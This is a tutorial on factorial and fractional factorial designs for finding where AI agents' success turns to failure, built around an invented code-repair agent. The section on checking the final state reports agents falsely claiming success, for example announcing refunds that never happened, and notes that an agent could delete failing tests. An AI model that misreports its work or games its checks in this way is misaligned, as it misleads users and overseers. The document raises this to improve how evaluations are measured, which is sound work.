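# Factorial experiments on environments: locating the conditions under which AI agents succeed or fail

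## What is being located, and why factors must be varied together

In a factorial experiment, the investigator changes several conditions together, according to a plan, so that the results show what each condition does and whether its effect depends on the others. Agricultural statisticians developed the method in the 1920s and 1930s, and manufacturers, psychologists and engineers later adopted it. It also suits AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a chain of actions such as opening files, running commands and reading the output. An agent may repair software reliably in one setting and fail in another that looks only slightly harder. The experimenter wants to know where between the two settings the agent starts to fail, and which conditions move that point.

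### An invented repair agent

An invented experiment illustrates every step of the method, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In it, an agent repairs faults in a simulated code repository, a store of program files that the experimenter can make as difficult to work with as the test requires. The experimenter controls five conditions.

| Factor | Low level (−1) | High level (+1) |
|---|---|---|
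| A: dependent steps in the repair | 4 | 12 |
| B: information missing from the instructions | no | yes |
| C: tool calls that fail | 0% | 15% |
| D: irrelevant files | few | many |
| E: error messages | full | bare |

Steps are dependent when each one needs the result of the step before it. A tool call is the agent's request to another program, for instance to run a test. A full error message contains where and why something went wrong, while a bare one contains only the fact that something did.

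Each of the five conditions is a factor, and each value the experimenter tests for it is a level. Statisticians often code the low level as −1 and the high level as +1, whatever the units, so the easy setting of the repair task has all five factors at −1. A design point is a combination of one level from each factor, so five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 design points. A run is one attempt by the agent at one design point, and further runs at the same point are repeats.

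### Success probability, threshold and boundary

The agent has to stay fixed, with the same language model, instructions, tools, and limits on time and calls. Even then, two runs at one design point can end differently, because the model's output is partly random and the simulator may supply a different fault. The success probability at a design point x, written p(x), is the long-run share of runs that this agent passes there. Nine passes in ten runs give a fairly rough estimate of p(x). Changing the model or rewording the instructions makes a new agent with its own function p.

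When the length of the repair varies and the other four factors stay fixed, success probability might fall from 90% to 10% as the repair grows longer. The number of steps at which it crosses 50% is the threshold for A. The 50% level is a convention, and an operator who needs nine repairs in ten to work would use the 90% threshold, which occurs at fewer steps. There may also be no threshold within the tested range, if the agent passes most runs at every length or fails most runs at every length.

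The threshold for A generally shifts when C changes, so a single threshold is rarely enough. The success boundary is the set of factor combinations at which p(x) equals the stated value. For two factors that vary by degrees, such as A and C, the boundary is normally a curve with mostly successful conditions on one side and mostly unsuccessful ones on the other. A third such factor turns the curve into a surface. Factors with only two settings divide the boundary into separate pieces, so with B, D and E each at one of two levels, the repair agent can have up to eight different curves in the plane of A and C.

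AI developers use "threshold" in a different sense. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes capability thresholds as levels of AI capability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" in this way, and adds "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach such a level before its next full assessment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and its later revisions likewise tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though it conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under all these policies, the company sets the threshold in advance and the models change,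 whereas in an environment experiment the experimenter keeps the agent fixed, varies the conditions and has to estimate the threshold. The two are still related, because a model's capability is always tested in some environment, and its score might have been different in another.

### Main effects and interaction in a table of four

Suppose the experimenter keeps B, D and E at their easy levels and tests both levels of A with both levels of C. The success rates are as follows.

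| | No tool calls fail (C low) | 15% of tool calls fail (C high) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dependent steps (A low) | 90% | 90% |
| 12 dependent steps (A high) | 90% | 10% |

The main effect of a factor is the change in the average outcome when that factor goes from low to high, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Short repairs succeed 90% of the time on average, and long ones succeed (90 + 10)/2 = 50% of the time, so the main effect of A is −40 percentage points. The table is symmetrical, so the main effect of C is also −40 points.

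Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The effect of A, lengthening the repair, is 0 when no calls fail and −80 points when 15% of calls fail. The usual measure of the interaction is half the difference between these two conditional effects, (−80 − 0)/2 = −40 points. Taking half the difference between the effects of C for long and short repairs gives the same answer.

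*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935), which set out the method for a general scientific audience, includes the factor of one half in the interaction for two reasons. Main effects and the interaction are then estimated with equal precision, and the individual comparisons can be recovered by adding and subtracting. The effect of A with reliable tools is its main effect minus the interaction, −40 − (−40) = 0, and with unreliable tools it is their sum, −80. The main effect of −40 is a correct average of these two effects but matches neither, which is a good reason not to report main effects alone when the interaction is large.

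Yates also warned that the statistician has "provisionally imposed" the additive rule behind these definitions rather than derived it from the data. Percentage points are one choice of scale, and the same results can show a larger or smaller interaction on another, such as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

A simple mechanism could produce figures like those in the table. Suppose the agent may make at most twelve tool calls, each step takes one successful call, calls fail independently, and one run in ten goes wrong for unrelated reasons. A four-step repair leaves eight spare calls for retries, so a 15% failure rate barely lowers the agent's chance of success. A twelve-step repair succeeds only if all twelve calls work, so its success probability is 0.9 × 0.85¹², or about 13%, close to the 10% in the table.

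The same arithmetic gives a success boundary, the rate of failed calls at which the agent's success probability drops to 50%. That rate is about 5% with twelve steps, about 36% with eight, and about 68% with four. How unreliable the tools can become before the agent fails therefore depends heavily on the number of steps.

### What changing one factor at a time misses

The familiar alternative is to change one condition at a time from a baseline, restoring each before changing the next. In the repair task, the experimenter starts from the easy setting, where the success rate is 90%. Lengthening the repair leaves the rate at 90%, and so does restoring it to four steps and making 15% of calls fail. The experimenter would probably conclude, wrongly, that neither factor matters. Even a thousand repeats at each of these three settings would not correct the mistake, because the fourth cell of the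 table, a long repair with failing calls, would still be empty.

Starting from the hard corner produces the opposite mistake. The agent succeeds 10% of the time there, and either shortening the repair or mending the tools alone raises the rate to 90%. Each factor seems to account for 80 points, and a careless reader might expect a gain of 160 from changing both. The agent is the same in both cases, so the difference in each factor's estimated effect comes from the choice of baseline.

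Yates gave an example from a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas. Total yields over six plots were 317.3 pounds with neither fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. An experimenter who had tested nitrogen only on ground already dressed with potash would have thought the response trivial, which Yates called "a seriously erroneous judgment". The interaction was not statistically significant, so this trial is better read as an illustration of the danger than as proof of it.

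The evidence is clearer in a better-known industrial case. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF wanted to test a cheaper part, and the statistician Christer Hellstrand persuaded them to vary two other features in the same eight runs. Changing the heat treatment alone raised the relative life of a bearing from 18 to 21, and changing the shape of the outer ring alone raised it to 23. Making both changes raised it to 106, an effect manufacturers had not found in decades of making such bearings. Adding the separate gains would have predicted 26.

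Varying factors together also takes fewer runs than varying them one at a time. Suppose the experimenter wants to compare 16 runs with 16 others for each of the five factors in the repair example. Varying one factor at a time takes 96 runs, 16 at the baseline and 16 at each of five altered settings. A factorial experiment needs only 32, one at each design point, because each factor is low in 16 of them and high in the other 16. The precision is only roughly equal, since pass-or-fail results vary more when the pass rate is near 50% than when it is near 90%. Yates worked out a case less favourable to the factorial design, with three fertilizers at three levels each on 54 plots. Three separate trials would have allowed a layout with half the error variance per plot, but the factorial design was still 50% more efficient on the main effects.

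### From field trials to simulation

Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, had combined treatments in this way as early as 1852, in a barley field where each form of nitrogen met every combination of potash and superphosphate. The prevailing advice was nonetheless to keep trials simple. In 1926 the station's director, John Russell, wrote that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Ronald Fisher, a statistician whom Russell had recruited, replied the same year in *The arrangement of field experiments* that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Speed notes that Fisher could not then have pointed to one experiment successfully designed and analysed on these principles, but by 1935 Rothamsted was using factorial designs extensively. In 1945 David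 Finney introduced the fractional factorial, which saves runs by testing only a chosen subset of the level combinations, but leaves certain effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, published the following year, suggested that such fractions become useful at about five factors. Also in 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published very small designs for screening many factors at once. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson shifted the aim from finding out which factors matter to fitting a response surface, an equation that gives the outcome as a function of the factors. From the late 1970s, statisticians developed space-filling designs for experiments on computer simulations. These designs spread points through the whole range of the factors and not only at its corners.

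### When one factor at a time is enough

Changing one factor at a time can identify the best combination even when it mispredicts the size of the effect. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of university lecture notes, says of this approach that "It doesn't work", which is too strong for the notes' own example. An imaginary corn crop yields 10 units with a basic variety and little fertilizer, 12 with more fertilizer, 14 with a better variety and 18 with both. Someone who changed one factor at a time would predict 16 for the combination. That is 2 too low, but they would still correctly choose the better variety with more fertilizer.

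So the method works acceptably where factors act nearly independently, but it is hard to know beforehand whether they do. Yates thought independence more plausible in manufacturing than in biology, and judged that interactions are rather rarely certain to be negligible. There is some reason to expect interactions when testing agents, because every obstacle uses up part of the same limited budget of calls and time, as in the twelve-call example.

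A narrow question can also justify a narrow experiment. If a company's agent will only ever face twelve-step repairs with complete instructions, few irrelevant files and full error messages, then a series of runs at rising rates of tool failure measures the threshold the company needs. Spending half the runs on four-step repairs would make that estimate worse. Yates conceded that an experiment spread over several crop varieties measures the response of a chosen variety less accurately than an experiment devoted to it. But the company cannot assume that its result applies to other repairs.

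Changing one factor at a time is also reasonable when runs are quick and cheap, the effects are large compared with the noise, and the aim is to improve a system step by step rather than to map its behavior across conditions. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage considered this kind of stepwise search in 1947, and Cuthbert Daniel defended one-at-a-time plans in 1973. A programmer who changes one line and reruns a failing test does the same, usually with good reason.

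Yates noted that losing part of an experiment harms a factorial design more than a simple trial, and advised against very complex designs where serious accidents are likely. He also cautioned that when some treatments may cause partial or complete failure, the experimenter cannot assume that the error is the same throughout. This matters for agents because they can fail outright. If no run succeeds when 15% of tool calls fail, half of the 32 design points yield only failures and cannot show whether missing information or bare error messages would have made performance worse. A few single-factor runs beforehand would reveal the problem in time to choose a lower failure rate.

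## Choosing the factors, their levels and the measure of success

An experiment can detect only the effects of the conditions the experimenter varies, within the range they test, on the outcome they record. Later analysis cannot make up for omitting a condition or testing the wrong range.

### Finding candidate factors

Past failures are the obvious source of factors to test. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) read 142 failed runs by three language models on customer service, file handling, sales records and medical records. For each run they marked the first subtask that went wrong, because an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong record, spoils every later step. They found six kinds of failure. Some agents never found information they needed, or lost track of where they were in the environment. Others had the information but compared or ranked it wrongly, broke a business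 rule, or ignored a user's instruction. The rest ran out of turns or tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

Most of these suggest a condition the experimenter could set. For the repair agent, failures to find information suggest varying the number of irrelevant files and the gaps in the instructions. Errors in handling tool output suggest varying the length of that output, and exhausted budgets suggest varying the number of steps and of failing tool calls, which use up turns on retries. Song and colleagues also changed the environments, for instance by having the tools do the ranking and rule-checking, and the same agents' success on unseen tasks rose by 6.7 to 12.5% on average, which is fairly good evidence that such conditions matter. But the models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and a newer agent may well fail for other reasons, so it is also worth reading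 a dozen failed runs by the agent under test.

Past failures cannot reveal a condition that nobody has varied, so a checklist of environment attributes helps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes environments by eight attributes, including whether the agent can observe the whole environment or only part of it, whether an action always has the same result, whether observations include images as well as text, and whether other agents are present. These are mostly either-or distinctions, but some can be expressed as numbers. For example, partial observation can be expressed as the share of files the agent may open, and randomness as the share of tool calls that fail.

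Numerical factors are preferable where there is a choice, because only they can have a threshold. In the repair experiment, dependent steps (A) and failing calls (C) are numerical, while missing information (B) and the style of error message (E) are categorical. The levels for irrelevant files (D) are "few" and "many", and the experimenter should record how many files each level means.

### What to vary, what to fix and what to leave

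Many other conditions affect the result without being of interest. In *A Systematic Approach to Planning for a Designed Industrial Experiment*, Coleman and Montgomery (1993) sort all of them into three groups before drawing up a design: those the experimenter varies on purpose, those the experimenter holds constant, and nuisance factors, which influence the outcome but which the experimenter cannot or chooses not to fix. In their example, engineers machining jet engine parts kept the cutting fluid at a constant temperature by running the machine for thirty minutes before the first cut. The machine had four spindles that might cut differently, so the engineers could either balance the runs across the spindles or assign runs to spindles at random.

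For the repair agent, the main nuisance factor is the particular fault. Some faults are harder than others even with the same number of steps, and if the hard ones are mostly in the runs where tool calls fail, their difficulty will look like an effect of the tool failures. The remedy is to use the same set of faults at every level of C, and to build the long repairs as extended versions of the short ones.

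Measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With the actual proportions in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

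Wiesbrock concludes that test cases should occur in proportion to their frequency in real use, and objects to systematic combinations of conditions because they ignore those frequencies. The objection is sound if the aim is a single figure for overall reliability. When tool failure is a factor in a two-level design, tools fail in half the runs, however rare such failures are in practice, so the average over the design is not a good estimate of the agent's success rate in service. The objection matters less for locating the boundary between success and failure, which depends on the success probability at each design point and not on how often that point occurs. An experimenter who wants both the boundary and an overall figure can estimate the success probabilities first, then weight them by real frequencies. The weights have to be for combinations of conditions, since real conditions often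 occur together, such as cold weather and winter.

### Factors that can change separately

A factor is useful only if the experimenter can change it while the others stay fixed. Suppose a four-step repair involves four files and a twelve-step repair involves twelve. If the repository also has 40 irrelevant files, one file in eleven is relevant to the short repair, but about one in four is relevant to the long one, so lengthening the repair also makes the search easier. Defining D as a ratio rather than a count, say ten irrelevant files for each relevant one, keeps the difficulty of the search the same, but long repairs then need a larger repository.

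The limit on tool calls raises the same problem, with larger consequences. Under the flat limit of twelve calls assumed earlier, a longer repair also leaves the agent fewer spare calls. If the limit were three calls per step, the agent would have 36 calls for a twelve-step repair and would hardly ever run out at a 15% failure rate. All four cells of the earlier table would then be about 90%, and the interaction of −40 points would vanish. An operator who imposes a flat limit needs to know what happens under it, but an experimenter who asks whether length itself causes failure should fix the number of calls per step.

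Difficulty presets change several factors at once, without separating their effects. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tested agents on 37 small grid-based puzzle and navigation tasks, each with four difficulty levels. A program generates a new layout for every run, using parameters set by the difficulty level. In a task about dodging obstacles, for example, a harder level has more obstacles, faster obstacles and a larger grid. The table gives the average success rates.

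| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
| PPO, trained by trial and error on each task | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on a solver's moves | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |
| Mean | .548 | .334 | .215 | .173 |

Success falls steadily from .548 to .173, so the presets do order the tasks by difficulty, as Berseth designed them to. But the fall cannot be attributed to any one condition, because the conditions always rise together and so are completely aliased. In the obstacle task, the number of obstacles, their speed, the size of the grid or some combination of these could explain the whole fall. More repeats at the same four levels would not separate their effects.

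In the table, PPO does better than GPT-5 mini on easy tasks and worse on all the others, so something in the harder levels hurts it more, but we cannot tell what from scores on the presets alone. For the task with obstacles, testing low and high values of obstacle number, speed and grid size in all eight combinations would help considerably in finding the cause. The levels are only settings for a generator, so this should not require building new environments.

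### Keeping the agent fixed

The agent's own conditions can move a threshold as far as any factor in the environment. The easiest to overlook is the harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, carries out its tool calls and controls when to retry or stop. Suppose an update to the repair agent's harness adds one automatic retry after each failed call, and the retry does not count towards the limit of twelve. A call now fails only if both attempts fail, so a 15% failure rate becomes 0.15², or about 2%. The success probability for twelve-step repairs rises from about 13% to about 68%, and the 50% threshold for failing calls moves from about 5% to about 22%. An experimenter unaware of the update would attribute the improvement to the model or to an easier environment.

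The harness can have just as large an effect. Berseth scored agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a reference solver's performance. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to move immediately and 0.228 when it had to reason briefly first. Describing the grid in ordinary sentences instead of a compact map of characters lowered the second score to 0.181. After fine-tuning on 250,000 examples of the solver's moves, the model scored about 0.45 with either harness. The effect of the harness thus depends on the model, so a result from one pairing may not hold for another.

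Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, offer a good template for keeping such things apart. Their system tests agents on calculations in particle physics and has a separate setting for each of six components:

- the task, including the correct answer and the marking scheme
- the scaffolding, meaning the formulas, data and guidance supplied with the task
- the model, including its version and reasoning settings
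- the harness
- the specialist tools and skills added to the harness
- the provider, the service through which the experimenter reaches the model

The software also records the limits on resources and cost, the versions of outside programs, and any intervention by the evaluator. In an experiment on environments, most factors belong in the first two components, and the other four normally stay fixed. The scaffolding is a useful way to vary what information is missing. In one calculation, the experimenter can supply only the problem, add data on how particles are produced, or add both those data and the incoming flux of particles, while the required answer and the marking stay the same.

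Menzo and colleagues used the system to measure the effect of specialist tools. On eight symbolic calculations with ten runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 6 of 80 runs without the tools and 63 of 80 with them, while GPT-5.5 completed all 80 without them. The runs with tools also included instructions to use them, and the two sets of runs used slightly different versions of the harness, Claude Code. In a second, longer calculation, GPT models ignored the tools in preliminary runs until the experimenters added a note recommending them. Menzo and colleagues state that the measured difference includes the effect of these changes. Because the difference is more than 70 percentage points, the tools are almost certainly the main cause, but a difference of 5 points would be impossible to interpret.

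That longer calculation also cannot show whether a difference between the Claude and GPT families comes from the models or from their harnesses. The two Claude models ran only in Claude Code, and the two GPT models ran only in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

Some agent settings are outside the experimenter's control. A provider may update a model under the same name, and a subscription application may choose the model version, instructions and tools together. Experimenters can best protect against this by recording whatever version the service reports and running the design points in random order. With random order, a change in the service halfway through affects all levels of every factor about equally. If all the short repairs ran in the first week and all the long ones in the second, the change would look like an effect of length.

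### Placing the levels with a pilot

An experiment misses a real effect if a factor's two levels are too close together. If they are too far apart, it detects the effect but gives little information about where the change occurs. The repair agent illustrates both problems, assuming twelve dependent steps, twelve calls and the harness with one automatic retry.

| Tool calls that fail | Success probability |
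|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 60% | under 1% |

With levels of 0% and 5%, detecting the 3-point difference in success rate would take well over a thousand runs at each level. With 0% and 60%, ten runs at each level would probably give about nine passes at 0% and none at 60%. The experimenter would learn that broken tools stop the agent, which was already expected, and that the threshold is somewhere between the two levels. Levels of 10% and 30% lie on either side of the threshold and leave room for other factors to raise or lower the success rate at both.

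*How do you select and scale the process variables?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, advises engineers to be "bold, but not foolish" in choosing levels. Extreme settings may be impossible to run, or may fall in a range where the outcome no longer changes. Coleman and Montgomery cite a more exact rule from the statistician J. S. Hunter, to choose levels expected to shift the outcome by one standard deviation of its ordinary variation. For a single pass-or-fail run the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 percentage points when the success probability p is 50% and 30 when it is 90%. The shift from 80% to 29% in the table fits the rule well. Applying the rule to every factor gives each a similar chance of showing an effect. The size of an effect depends partly on the chosen range, so a statement such as "length matters more than tool failure" is meaningless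 without the levels.

The experimenter does not have the table in advance, so a pilot is needed to find the steep part of the curve. For the repair agent, a reasonable pilot has about ten runs with every factor at its easy level, ten with every factor at its hard level, and a few at settings in between. If the agent passes every run at the hard levels, those levels are too mild. If it passes none, they are probably too harsh, although an agent with a success probability of about 25% could still fail all ten. A range that suits long repairs may be useless for short ones. With four steps and twelve calls, the agent would succeed about 90% of the time even if 60% of calls failed. The experimenter can raise the low level of A from four steps to about eight, or accept that part of the design will give only passes.

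Coleman and Montgomery recommend writing down the expected effects before the experiment, since comparing them with the results makes it easier to see what was learned. They report that the teams they worked with never regretted trial runs, which saved some experiments from disaster. Trial runs are for choosing levels, and the main experiment needs faults that were not used in them, because tuning environments until an agent fails can bias later measurements.

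They also warn of setting error, the difference between the level the experimenter intends and the one that occurs. This matters for random tool failures. At a nominal failure rate of 15%, twelve calls produce 1.8 failures on average, but about one run in seven has none. The simulator should log the actual number. The main analysis should still use the nominal rate, because the actual number depends partly on the agent's own behavior. An agent that makes more calls will meet more failures.

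### Checking that every design point is solvable

Factor levels that are sensible individually may be impossible to combine. The handbook's example is very low pressure with a very high flow of gas. For the repair agent, a limit of ten calls is more than enough for a four-step repair but makes a twelve-step repair impossible. An experimenter who overlooks this will see the agent fail every run at that design point and will find a strong interaction between length and budget that has nothing to do with the agent's ability.

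The most convincing way to check that each design point is solvable is to solve it by other means. Berseth wrote reference solvers for all 37 tasks, and they come close to the best possible play on most of them, though not always where other characters in the game move unpredictably. The solver needs to work under the same limits as the agent and with the same information. A solver that reads the full fault report shows that a repair exists, but not that anyone could find it from incomplete instructions. Any fact missing from the instructions should be available somewhere in the repository, so that the agent has to search for it. Otherwise, the agent can succeed only by guessing.

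When the environment is partly random, the solver's success rate is more useful than whether it can complete the task. The original version of the repair task had twelve steps, a budget of twelve calls, a 15% failure rate per call and no automatic retry. Even a flawless agent would finish only 0.85¹², or 14%, of the repairs. The 10% in the earlier table is therefore not far below the best any agent could do there, and a better model would barely improve on it. An operator with those limits would still run into this boundary, but it reflects the call budget rather than the agent's ability. Reporting the solver's success rate beside the agent's helps readers tell these two causes of failure apart.

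Experimenters sometimes have to drop a combination. Menzo and colleagues left two tasks out of their comparison because the specialist tools could not handle them. This kept the comparison fair but limited the result to tasks the tools support.

### Choosing the outcome

Locating a success boundary requires a definition of success. Pass or fail is the least informative definition, though it is the natural choice. Coleman and Montgomery prefer a continuous measure because a binary one discards the difference between a near miss and a complete failure. They add that an outcome should not lie near a natural limit, since it is hard to tell a yield of 99.5% from one of 99.8%. It is similarly hard to tell apart agents that pass nearly every task, or agents that fail nearly every task.

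One alternative is the share of steps completed. Suppose the agent gets each dependent step right with probability 0.95 and stops at its first mistake. It passes 81% of four-step repairs and 54% of twelve-step repairs, a drop of 27 points. The average share of steps completed is 88% for the short repairs and 73% for the long ones, a drop of 15 points. For the same runs, the effect of length is almost twice as large under all-or-nothing scoring. The share of steps still separates the design points when every run fails, which makes it useful in a pilot. But a program with eleven of its twelve corrections may be as useless as one with none, so a boundary based on partial completion could lead an operator to trust the agent where it does not work. All-or-nothing scoring, however, can make steady changes in ability look like sudden jumps.

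Partial credit also requires choosing weights and cut-offs. In the long physics calculation, Menzo and colleagues gave 40% of the marks for accuracy in the predicted number of events, 30% for the edges of the region the detector could explore, and the rest for smaller items. With a pass mark of 0.9, agents without specialist tools passed 3 of 20 runs. When success instead meant that three main quantities were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the correct values, the same agents passed 6 of 20. With the tools, they passed all 20 under either definition. The choice of definition therefore doesn't change the conclusion that the tools help, but it can double the success rate measured without them.

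It is therefore best to fix the pass rule before the main experiment and to store the separate measurements as well as the combined score. The handbook similarly advises engineers interested in the ratio of two rates to record both rates, not just the ratio. Menzo and colleagues keep the files each agent produced so they can apply a new marking scheme without rerunning the agents.

### Checking the final state

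Whatever the rule for success, the experimenter should apply it to the final state of the environment, not to the agent's account of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it has not. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. One of the paper's datasets contains 9,876 runs of simulated customer service by eight model families.

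False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. Only the agent could change the records in the airline and retail tasks, while in telecom the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. Advani doesn't treat this contrast as proof that a second party prevents false claims, because telecom was the only setting with one, had only 15 cases, and differed from the others in other ways.

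The variation is a problem for a factorial experiment whatever its cause. Judged by the final state, agents succeeded in 78% of airline runs and 89% of telecom runs. Counting every false claim as a pass would have made these figures about 88% and 89%, nearly erasing the difference. Because the error is concentrated in certain conditions, it distorts the effects the experiment is supposed to measure and does more harm than an error that was equally common everywhere. It may also vary with difficulty. In a second set of data, from coding agents working with simulated personal apps, the share of false claims among failures with an explicit verdict fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

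Asking another language model to judge the run is not a safe substitute. Advani tested five judges with several kinds of prompt on the customer service data, and measured how often a judge ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion.

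For the repair agent, a program should run hidden tests on the repository after the agent stops. This is not a complete safeguard either. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27 to 78% of the successes reported on a related benchmark involved some breach of procedure, such as a skipped policy check. An agent that deletes a failing test may leave a repository that looks repaired, so it should not have access to the tests. The pass rule should also include any step that the operator would insist on.

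## Two-level designs: full factorials and fractions

After settling the factors, levels and pass rule, the experimenter chooses which combinations of levels, or design points, to run. A full factorial design includes every combination. Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of design points, so ten factors need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. A fractional design includes only a half, a quarter or a smaller share of the points, and the choice of points determines which effects the experimenter can estimate separately.

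### Computing effects from a table of signs

Three factors are enough to show the arithmetic. The table below gives the repair agent's success rate for every combination of length (A), missing information (B) and failing tool calls (C), with few irrelevant files and full error messages throughout. The rates are invented, and the four for complete instructions (B low) are the same as in the earlier two-by-two table.

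| Point | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 90% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 90% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 80% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 60% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 90% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 10% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 70% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 10% |

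The columns for A, B and C give the settings for each run. A changes sign every row, B every two rows and C every four, so every combination occurs exactly once. The other four columns are only for the analysis. The sign for AB in each row is the product of the signs for A and B, and the sign for ABC is the product of all three.

Each effect is the sum of the success rates, with the signs from its column, divided by four (half the number of points). For A this is (−90 + 90 − 80 + 60 − 90 + 10 − 70 + 10)/4 = −40 percentage points, which equals the average for long repairs (42.5%) minus the average for short ones (82.5%). The other effects are −15 for B, −35 for C, 0 for AB, −30 for AC, +5 for BC and +10 for ABC.

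The three-factor interaction ABC is half the difference between the AC interaction at the two levels of B. The AC interaction is −40 with complete instructions and −20 with information missing, so ABC is (−20 + 40)/2 = +10. This happens because long repairs with failing calls succeed only 10% of the time even with complete instructions. Missing information can therefore lower their success rate by at most 10 points.

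Any two of the seven columns are orthogonal, meaning that they have the same sign in four rows and opposite signs in the other four. As a result, a real effect of one factor does not bias the estimate for another, and dropping a term from the analysis leaves the other estimates unchanged. But estimating an average and seven effects uses all the information in the eight success rates, so they can't also provide an estimate of random error. In *Work Smarter, Not Harder*, a tutorial on simulation experiments, Sanchez, Sanchez and Wan (2020) suggest either repeating the runs or assuming that some of the interactions are zero.

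Statistical software may report these effects at half their size, because a regression coefficient measures the change for one coded unit, and going from −1 to +1 is a change of two. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) also notes this difference.

### The 16-point half fraction

A full design for all five factors has 32 points and yields estimates of 32 quantities: the average, 5 main effects, 10 two-factor interactions and 16 interactions among three or more factors. If the last 16 are close to zero, half of the estimates are of no use.

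The standard way to give up that half comes from Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2ᵏ⁻ᵖ Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*. The experimenter writes out all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, multiplies the four signs in each row to get the sign of ABCD, and uses that sign as the setting for E. For example, a long repair with failing calls, complete instructions and few irrelevant files has the signs +, −, + and − for A to D. Their product is +, so E is + and the error messages are bare. Statisticians write the design as 2⁵⁻¹, meaning five two-level factors in half of the 2⁵ combinations.

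The cost is that E and ABCD now have identical columns. Whatever the results are, the calculation for one gives the same number as the calculation for the other, so the two effects are aliases. Finding all the other aliases takes only two rules of algebra. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I, and multiplying by I changes nothing. Multiplying both sides of E = ABCD by E therefore gives

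I = ABCDE,

which is called the defining relation. Multiplying it by A gives A = BCDE, and multiplying it by AB gives AB = CDE. Every main effect thus has a four-factor interaction as its alias, and every two-factor interaction has a three-factor one. The number computed for A is an estimate of the sum A + BCDE, and it is a good estimate of A if BCDE is small.

The 16 points are those with an odd number of hard conditions: five points with one, ten with three, and one with all five. The all-easy setting belongs to the other half, with E = −ABCD, which has the same aliases but estimates differences such as A − BCDE. An experimenter who wants the all-easy baseline in the main experiment can run that half instead, but it omits the all-hard setting.

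### An eight-point quarter fraction, and a false effect of length

Halving the design again leaves eight points. Start with the eight combinations of A, B and C, then set D = AB and E = AC. These two equations, called generators, give I = ABD and I = ACE. Their product must also equal I, and since A appears in it twice and cancels, the full defining relation is

I = ABD = ACE = BCDE.

Multiplying through by A gives A = BD = CE = ABCDE. The next table shows the results for every column, leaving out interactions among three or more factors.

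| Column | What the estimate contains |
|---|---|
| A | A + BD + CE |
| B | B + AD |
| C | C + AE |
| D | D + AB |
| E | E + AC |
| BC | BC + DE |
| BE | BE + CD |

Suppose now that the length of the repair has no effect in the range tested. If information is missing but there are few irrelevant files, the agent finds it by searching the repository. If there are many irrelevant files but the instructions are complete, they lead the agent to the right file. The agent succeeds 10% of the time when it faces both problems (B and D both high) and 90% of the time otherwise.

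| Point | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 90% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 90% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 90% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 10% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 90% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 90% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 90% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 10% |

The four long repairs average (90 + 10 + 90 + 10)/4 = 50% and the four short ones average 90%, so the estimated effect of A is −40 points. A actually has no effect, and the whole −40 is the BD interaction. In the table, B and D have opposite settings whenever A is low, so the one combination that defeats the agent occurs only in long repairs. An experimenter who took the estimate at face value would wrongly conclude that the agent cannot handle long repairs.

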